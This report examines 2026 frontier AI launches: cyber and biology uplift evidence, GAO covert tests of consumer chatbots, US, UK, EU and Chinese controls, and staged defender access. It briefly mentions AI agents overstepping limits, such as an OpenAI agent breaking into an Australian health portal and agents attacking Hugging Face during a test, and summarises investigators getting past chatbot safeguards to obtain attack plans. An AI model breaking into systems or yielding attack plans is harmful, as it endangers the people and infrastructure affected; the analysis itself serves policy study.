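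Three months earlier, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The 2025 version of the framework reserved it for models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy tested something close to this, and UK AISI considered the result to support OpenAI's assessment of both models, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

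The "Critical" designation describes what the model can do without its safeguards. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing a public version of Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests. The company could still consider the product safe enough to sell, but the designation made the quality of the safeguards much more important.

### Older models and the benefits to defenders

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit for it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked at these two skills separately in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

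It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave the model to members of Project Glasswing. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to use it. An older model might have found many of the same flaws with that much extra searching.

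The security startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a known flaw is usually easier than finding it in a large program, so this is only partial evidence that the small models could replace Mythos Preview. The results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, are more informative. Its maintainers had reportedly already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. There may have been little left to find, but that would also suggest the earlier tools had worked well.

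The best available alternative was already good at finding flaws, so withholding Mythos would have denied attackers less help with that task than its test scores suggest. It would have denied them more help with writing exploits, but even there Mythos's advantage shrinks with time, since the best open-weight model that UK AISI tested trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks.

Defenders gained from the same abilities. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models including Mythos had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, although the model found no new classes of flaw. The model can check whether a suspected flaw is real by writing an exploit for it, which saves maintainers from investigating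 false alarms. Government defenders may have benefited too. An unnamed US official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems during a joint test with intelligence agencies, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*.

Calculations of uplift should include these benefits. If a model makes 10 extra attacks possible but helps maintainers fix flaws that would have allowed 15 others, its net uplift is −5. Net uplift can become positive if attackers get the model first or hospitals are slow to install the fixes. Epoch AI concluded that if abilities like Mythos's became widely available, organisations would probably have to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

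### Biology

Unlike the cyber evidence, the biology evidence includes a randomised trial with a comparison group, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a set of laboratory tasks and let some use language models while the others had only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the whole set, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

About four of the 77 people with models succeeded, compared with about five of the 76 without them, so one more or one fewer success would have changed the comparison. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval for the difference of roughly 9 percentage points worse with models to 6 points better. At the upper end, models would nearly double the success rate. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect on novices, such as raising their success rate to 30%, but weak evidence against a moderate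 one.

The trial also tested models from mid-2025. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared, and such trials take months to run and publish, so they will always lag behind the models on sale. For the models tested, the result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a would-be bioterrorist gets about as much from a language model as from the internet. It is hard to say how far that extends to a model released a year later.

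Most of the public evidence on newer models comes from the developers, who publish system cards describing their own tests. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview has separate evaluations for known chemical and biological weapons, which the company calls CB-1, and new ones, which it calls CB-2. In its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

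That claim is compatible with the trial. Novices often fail because they lack practical laboratory skills, which written advice may not supply. A well-resourced group already has trained staff and a laboratory, so good advice on a hard design problem could help it much more. However, outsiders have no trial of expert groups to check Anthropic's judgement against. The company also chose the threshold and decided that its own model was below it. Its admission of significant uplift is probably more credible than its reassurance, since the admission was against its commercial interest.

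### Attack plans from consumer chatbots

The GAO's covert chatbot tests, published on 18 November, concerned physical attacks. Investigators picked the four most used services as of April 2026 and randomly assigned them the bombing and grid scenarios, according to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). The GAO did not disclose the prompts or which chatbot produced which plan.

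Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* reported that the investigators tested that spring's ordinary consumer versions of the Claude 4, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash lines. Delaying the next frontier model would therefore not stop people from getting the plans that the GAO obtained, because they could already get them from products on sale.

GAO investigators used commonly known techniques to get past the safeguards. One company told the GAO that about a third of more than 300 prompts had drawn refusals and another third had drawn safer alternatives, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Kevin Walsh of the GAO replied that the investigators had still got what they wanted. Stopping two requests in three does little to hinder someone who can keep asking. The only account suspension came after the testing had ended, according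 to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*.

The investigators checked the plans through research, site visits and expert interviews, and called them largely viable. They changed some checks for safety and did not test every instruction. But one plan proposed a date when the expected event was not taking place, and others relied on inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. The GAO said it had assessed whether the information could help with planning, which is a lower standard than showing that an attack would succeed.

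Anthropic's main objection was that the GAO had not measured uplift because it had no comparison group working without a model. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. Anthropic's objection is right, because without a comparison group we can't tell whether a patient person with a search engine would have produced equally good plans or given up.

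OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had added. It also reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said that only three of the original responses had fallen short of its policies, and that Astra refused the prompts that led to them. Nobody outside the company has verified this. Rerunning the same requests is also an easier test for the model than the original investigation, because an investigator who met a refusal would try something else.

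Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that they had improved their safeguards since the spring. SpaceXAI added that it considers paid American accounts, like those the GAO had used, less risky than free or foreign ones, and so moderates them differently. An attacker in the United States with a paid account would presumably have been in the same category as the investigators. Anthropic asked the GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

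### Harm traced to a public launch

There is much less evidence that a launch has led to serious harm than that models can do harmful things. Sceptics of the warnings about Mythos pointed out that GPT-5.5 had similar scores on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch did not cause a catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that some of those comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that others used benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum. Still, GPT-5.5 could finish a 32-step attack on a simulated network, and the fact that its launch caused no catastrophe is evidence against the most alarming predictions.

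Reports of actual attacks rarely name a model. Engadget mentioned in passing that an "AI-powered hack" had taken some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline for days, but did not connect it with any model or launch. The July attack on Hugging Face involved known models, but OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test, so it did not result from selling a model to the public.

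The lack of traced cases is only somewhat reassuring, because AI-assisted attacks are hard to trace. If a launch made successful ransomware attacks a few percent more common, the increase would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in their number. And Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so the absence of a disaster after its release is weak evidence of what a public launch without safeguards would have done.

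## How governments came to treat launches as security matters

Governments began to act on launches before anyone had traced a disaster to one. A launch is a security event, and not just a product release, to the extent that governments do three things:

- Security agencies learn about the model, or test it, before its release.
- Officials influence when it comes out or who can use it.
- Other states respond to the release or to the restrictions on it.

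This test covers only what governments do, not whether they were right to worry. A launch can also meet only one part of the test.

### The United States before Mythos

A company, not a government, decided on the first famous delay of a language model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote plausible continuations of any text, but held back the full version because it feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released a much smaller version immediately, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI set this schedule itself and chose the outside researchers who studied the model in the meantime.

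In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders test models before release, including for biological and cyber risks, and to protect unreleased weights from theft. The companies decided how much testing was enough, and the commitments themselves included no penalty for breaking them.

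In October 2023, the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* required companies developing "dual-use foundation models", a term it introduced, to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, how they protected the weights, and what they found when they tested the models for dangerous abilities. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Until officials settled on a better definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

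A common rule of thumb gives a sense of that number:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text,

where the parameters are the model's weights. A model with 1 trillion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, because 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ is roughly 10²⁶. A company can work this out before training starts, which makes the threshold easy to apply. But it measures the size of the effort, and a smaller model that happened to be very good at writing exploits would fall below it.

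The order required reports, but companies did not need permission to launch. It also asked the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways to regulate the training, deployment or publication of models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, so the administration was at least considering stronger controls.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was such a control, but it covered weights rather than launches. It put the unpublished weights of the most powerful models under export control, alongside advanced chips. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that it used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A company would have needed a licence to send the weights to many countries, but could still have sold foreigners access to a model running on American servers. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to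 comply.

Two months later, the US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* said Executive Order 14110 had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". On open weights, it said the choice between an open and a closed release was "fundamentally up to the developer". But it also told CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It warned of new risks from cyberattacks and weapons "in the near future", and said American models would probably be a preview of what foreign adversaries would soon have.

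Until April 2026, government testers had seen some models before launch, but officials had apparently not changed any developer's launch date or list of customers. That month, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to Washington to explain what the model could do, and US intelligence agencies helped to test it. By the end of June, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, and the Commerce Department had used export control law to stop foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models.

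On 26 June OpenAI announced that it was limiting access to its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. Only customers the administration had approved could use it, about 20 at first (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had discussed the release with OpenAI's chief executive two days earlier. OpenAI complied but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Officials had now influenced both the timing of a launch and the list of customers, which is the second part of the test.

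### Why the administration changed course

The simplest explanation is that Mythos could do things earlier models could not. The test results support this at least for writing exploits, and even Sacks, who opposes government approval, said there was "some truth" to the alarm. The Action Plan had predicted new security risks, so officials could reasonably think the prediction had come true sooner than they expected. But this doesn't explain why OpenAI could sell GPT-5.5 to the public, apparently without official limits, when it scored similarly to Mythos on many cyber tests.

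Sacks put much of the blame on Anthropic. On a podcast that O'Brien quoted, he said that Amodei had told Washington "he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos" and had "spiked the cortisol level". This account would help explain the timing and why GPT-5.5 was treated differently, since OpenAI had not raised a similar alarm. However, blaming the panic on one executive also supports Sacks's case against an approval regime, and officials may have reacted to Amodei's warning because he was right.

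Some critics suspected that the June order against Anthropic had little to do with risk. The Pentagon had already designated the company a national security risk after it raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war, and Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic had sued. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of research on Claude Fable 5 and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, did not also pose. He said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the government's action.

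Anthropic's quarrel with the administration may partly explain why it received an order while OpenAI received a request. It does little to explain why OpenAI received a request at all, because OpenAI had no comparable dispute with the administration and said that Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold.

Another possible motive is to secure American systems before anyone else gets the model. A senior official gave this reason in September for asking companies to withhold models from British testers. It also fits the treatment of Sol and Mythos 5. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers while Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline. That order makes more sense if officials wanted to choose the users than if they cared only about which version was more dangerous.

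The capability explanation, with Amodei's visit as the trigger, fits most of these events. A wish to protect American systems first explains the form of the restrictions better than hostility to Anthropic does. Whatever the motive, Congress had not passed a law setting out who decides or by what standard. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were choosing customers company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

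### British testing and American permission

Britain has mostly acted on the first part of the test, by having its own experts examine models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in this way since November 2023, and note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. But UK AISI depends on the goodwill of the companies and, as became clear in September 2026, of the White House.

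On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model" and that the companies were American. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, in a story that appeared in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

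It was less clear how much access Britain had lost. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already told a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic explained that only a set of US organisations had it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Yet UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. Nobody has published the request itself, and these facts are consistent with either a rule that Americans test first and allies later or two companies making different choices.

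The timing was awkward for the British government because Prime Minister Andy Burnham was at the United Nations that week, proposing that UK AISI take a leading role in AI safety. Other governments also had new reasons to want such testing. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* noted that Australian officials had disclosed, a day before Politico's report, that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal in June.

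In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would again be able to test the most powerful models before their release. He had lobbied for the change, according to press reports cited in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, and he said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped the talks. He confirmed that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list all the models it had access to. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. UK AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that the new arrangement has held so far.

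The episode meets all three parts of the test. American agencies wanted to see the models first, officials tried to decide who else could have them, and another government negotiated to regain access. When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A British law requiring companies to submit models for testing would not have solved this problem by itself, because Washington could make a conflicting request of an American company.

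### The European Union's power over its market

The European Union has the most detailed legal powers over general-purpose models, and it holds them as a market regulator. Developers' duties under the EU's AI Act began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the old American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that number or learning that it will, so the notice can come well before launch. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

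The developer does not need approval before it launches a model. If the Commission suspects a problem, however, it can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, and require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act's idea of systemic risk includes risks to public security, so the Commission could use these powers against a model that helps people attack hospitals. But the Commission's authority depends on the model being sold in Europe. If a developer launched a model only in the United States and a gang there used it to attack a hospital in Lyon, the Commission would have no European release to restrict. National security also remains the responsibility of the member states, and the Commission has no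 signals intelligence agency to tell it what a hostile intelligence service is looking for.

In June, American officials used a different power, export control. It let them control who used the model, including foreigners inside the United States, and act on secret information about threats. But it gave the company less certainty than the European rules, which a developer can read before it starts training and which let it challenge a decision in court. OpenAI's customers for Sol had to pass a review whose criteria were not public.

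Power over one market can still affect security elsewhere. If the Commission makes a company fix a weak safeguard, the company may well use the same fix for American customers, because running two versions costs money. But the threat of exclusion works only while the company wants to sell in Europe, and a developer that expects trouble can launch there later.

### China's rules on release

China gave officials a say over public launches before the United States did, for different reasons. Its rules for generative AI services, issued in July 2023, require chatbots to express "core socialist values". Developers must register their algorithms and undergo security assessments. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, examined whether this amounts to a licence. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang had reported that many firms only had to file their assessments with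 the local office of the internet regulator. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found that regulators treated registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. The Chinese lawyers Bit Wise interviewed gave contradictory answers, partly because the procedures kept changing.

If Sheehan is right, Chinese officials could delay a launch from the start, and Chinese launches met the second part of the test years before GPT-5.6 Sol did. Those officials were mostly worried about political danger. *China is worried AI threatens party rule*, a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Mint, described rules from November 2025 that require a chatbot to pass an ideological test before going public. It has to refuse at least 95% of the prompts meant to draw out forbidden answers, and at least 96% of its training data must count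 as "safe", according to 24.KG's *Китай ужесточил регулирование искусственного интеллекта*. Refusing these prompts is weak evidence that a chatbot can resist misuse by a determined attacker. Sheehan told the *Journal* that in recent tests, Chinese chatbots had been easier than American ones to jailbreak in English.

Cyberattacks became a more prominent reason for control in autumn 2026. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed new export restrictions on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk explained that companies would need a licence to export the weights and core technology of a large model that reached any one of three thresholds:

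- at least 10²⁶ training operations
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- "global leading capability", which means a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or amount of use

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) mentioned another condition, that developers had trained the model on "important data", a broad legal category for information that could endanger national security or the economy if leaked.

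ChinaTalk reported that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold, and that the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Four had passed the second. Many Chinese developers save computing power by building models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion at a time, and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb, with only the active parameters counted, gives

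6 × 5 × 10¹⁰ × 3 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

less than a tenth of the compute threshold. So counting parameters catches models that counting operations misses, but a developer can avoid it by stopping at 1.9 trillion.

The draft would also ban some exports, including AI tools for generating malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Akin noted, however, that the list falls under China's general law on technology exports, not its dual-use regime. ChinaTalk classed the controls on frontier models as mainly a way to protect intellectual property, but the security motive is easier to see in the bans on attack tools.

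Sheehan's earlier work with Scott Singer, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), offers a reason for the timing. It argued that Beijing loosens its rules when it feels technologically weak and tightens them when it feels strong. By October 2026 Chinese models had closed much of the gap with American ones, so a tighter rule is roughly what Singer and Sheehan would have predicted. The rule is not strong evidence for their theory, since more capable models are also more dangerous, and a government worried only about misuse might have acted at the same time.

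It is unclear how the draft would affect open weights. It exempts technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to publish quickly. The ministry also promised easier procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports involving open-source AI. But the first publication of new weights could itself count as an export, and ChinaTalk thought a question on the registration form might refer to it. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the restrictions as a proposal in December.

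Developers changed their releases anyway. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot AI had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. The draft may not have been the only cause. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. A company can also earn more from a model if customers cannot run it themselves.

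### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments' descriptions were otherwise nearly identical.

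The talks touched on launches in November. In a speech quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Sharing testing methods is much less sensitive than sharing test results. Chinese officials could test Chinese models better if they learned how CAISI builds a cyber range, but if they also learned which flaws an American model had found on it, they might be able to use those flaws.

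Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington announced new limits on China's access to AI technology. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel (Veja, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump also repeated his opposition to "globalist" regulation of AI during the trip.

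The channel is meant for incidents, such as an agent that escapes from a test and breaks into foreign systems. Neither government has publicly promised to warn the other before a company launches a model that could find flaws in the other's networks.

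## Staged access, open weights and how long a head start lasts

Under staged access, a developer releases a model to chosen users first and to the public later. This lets the people who maintain important software look for flaws in it before attackers have an equally capable model. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried this in 2026, and their results give some idea of how useful a head start is.

### Project Glasswing

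On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they could use it to look for flaws in their own and open-source software. Anthropic covered the early costs with its $100 million in credits. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times the later price of Mythos 5.

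Anthropic had no plans to sell Mythos Preview to the public. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It had also found one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. An attacker with the same model could presumably have found both flaws, so Anthropic wanted the maintainers to get to them first.

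On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company looked for organisations whose code many others rely on, and each had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

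In October Anthropic replaced this hand-picked list with an application process. Security professionals can now apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models with fewer safeguards. Glasswing members moved into the level called Specialized Access.

### Daybreak

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, had several levels of access from its launch in May. The Hacker News (2026) described three versions of the same model:

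- GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards, for general use
- GPT-5.5 with "Trusted Access for Cyber", for verified defensive work
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for authorised penetration testing and similar work

Organisations could ask OpenAI for a scan or contact its sales team. A tool called Codex Security then worked out how someone might attack their code, tested suspected flaws in an isolated environment and proposed repairs. Early partners included Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, Oracle and Palo Alto Networks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities*.

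In June OpenAI finished GPT-5.5-Cyber but still offered it only to verified defenders, with extra monitoring, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*. CyberMaterial reported that about 30 partners had access. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits also started Patch the Planet, which helps open-source projects fix the flaws that models find. ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* reported that more than 30 projects had joined, including curl and Python.

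OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two new access tiers in August, along with a newer model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. On the same day, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) described how security firms could build these models into their existing products. This could reach many more defenders than giving access only to named partners. For example, a small hospital could benefit through its security supplier without OpenAI having to vet the hospital.

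### How many flaws defenders fixed

After about a month and a half, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Cloudflare alone had found 400. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total.

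Better figures exist for the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself, because the company publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, copied those totals in May. The later figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
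| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers patched about 530 flaws between these dates, while Anthropic sent them about 3,500 more reports. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. In May the average serious flaw took two weeks to patch. Checking flaws is also slow, and Anthropic says this limits how many it can report. Of the 5,087 flaws reported by November, outside security firms had confirmed only 1,862 beforehand. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, and some may be false alarms.

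Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool, used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. OpenAI reported in June that human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 Codex Security findings as fixed, across more than 30,000 codebases. These are Anthropic's and OpenAI's own counts, and fixing a minor flaw in a customer's private code matters much less than fixing a serious one in software that runs on millions of machines.

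Outsiders have also questioned Anthropic's numbers. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic later released more details, and in September Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, compared them with the totals in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). He found only 202 fixes in the detailed records, compared with the 421 claimed on the dashboard. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

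Some of Anthropic's totals fell in November because it found many duplicate reports and stopped counting them, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). The patch count may also be too low, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. The exact figures are therefore doubtful, but Garrity and Anthropic agree that checking and repairing flaws now takes much longer than finding them.

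### The arithmetic of a head start

Suppose defenders always fix the same share of the remaining flaws in a given time. Then

flaws left = flaws at the start × (1/2)^(days ÷ half-life),

where the half-life is the time they need to fix half of what remains. With a half-life of 30 days, 1,000 flaws fall to 500 after 30 days, 250 after 60 and 125 after 90. With a half-life of 60 days, about 354 are left after 90.

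The open-source figures suggest a much longer half-life. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May. After another 164 days, maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws it had reported, including any reported after 22 May. Even if all 629 were among the original 1,596, about 61% of those would still have been open. This implies a half-life of at least about 227 days, if the counts are roughly right and most of the reports described real flaws.

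| Half-life | Left after 90 days | Left after 120 days | Left after 210 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 125 | 63 | 8 |
| 60 days | 354 | 250 | 88 |
| 230 days | 762 | 697 | 531 |

So in a four-month head start, a well-staffed company could fix nearly all the known flaws in its product, but typical open-source projects could fix less than a third of theirs. Paying people to review and repair open-source code might improve security more than another month's delay.

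The formula leaves out new flaws, which programmers add as they write code. If they add five a day and the half-life is 30 days, the number of flaws levels off at about 5 × 30 ÷ 0.693, or 216, however long the head start lasts. With a half-life of 60 days, it levels off at about 433.

It also assumes that everyone installs a patch as soon as it is available. If a hospital takes 30 days to install each one, on day 90 it has only the patches that existed on day 60, and 250 of the original 1,000 flaws are still open on its machines instead of 125. A patch can also increase the risk for a while to machines that don't have it yet, because attackers can compare the old and new code to see what the flaw was.

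An attacker may need only one flaw in the right place, so halving the number of flaws does not halve the number of successful attacks.

### When others catch up

A head start ends when attackers get an equally capable model somewhere else. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about 4 months behind the best closed ones, and in July UK AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months for cyber tasks. Anthropic expected in June that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. But a defender's head start depends more on when the first such model appears than on when many companies have one, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already come close to Mythos Preview on many cyber tests in May.

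Some evidence suggests the gap has been smaller in other areas. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 37 days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. Within a day, Kimi K3 had overtaken Fable 5 on a leaderboard for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. But building web pages is very different from breaking into a network, so UK AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months is probably a better guide to the gap in cyberattack capability.

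Rivals keep working while a developer tests its model, so each month the developer keeps the model to itself takes a month off any head start that defenders would have had.

Once a capable rival has caught up, further delay does little to stop it and can hurt defenders outside the partner programme. Suppose a foreign intelligence service gets a comparable model on day 120. A software company outside the programme starts with 1,000 flaws and, using ordinary tools, fixes half of those remaining every 60 days, so it has 250 left on day 120. With the withheld model, it could fix half every 30 days.

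- If the developer launches the model on day 120, the company has about 31 flaws left on day 210.
- If the developer waits until day 210, the company has about 88 left.

The intelligence service has its own model in both cases, so the extra 90-day wait only leaves it with 57 more flaws to exploit.

This calculation leaves out attackers who cannot build or steal a model. A ransomware gang might gain a lot from a public launch on day 120, so waiting could still be worthwhile if gangs are the main concern and the safeguards are weak. The case for waiting mostly disappears once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, because the gang can then use that one.

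Few defenders have had early access. Anthropic had about 200 partners in June, but thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, so at most about one in a thousand had access. Many of the others still benefit because they use software that the partners patch. But a hospital that wrote its own records system gets no such help with it unless somebody there has access to a good model.

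### Opening a service and publishing weights

A model that is safe enough to offer as a hosted service may not be safe enough to release as open weights, because the developer cannot fix its safeguards or suspend a customer once the weights are public.

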